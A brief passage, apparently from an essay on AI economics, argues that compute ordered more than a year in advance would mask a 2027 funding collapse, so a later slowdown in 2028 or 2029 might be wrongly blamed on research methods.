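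Delays make both mistakes more likely. Because Anthropic, and probably other labs, order capacity more than a year ahead, chips ordered in 2026 could keep arriving until the middle of 2028 even if funding collapsed in January 2027. Benchmark scores would keep rising through the slump, and many people would conclude that research doesn't need investors. The slowdown would appear in 2028 or 2029, perhaps after the markets had recovered, and people would naturally blame the methods.
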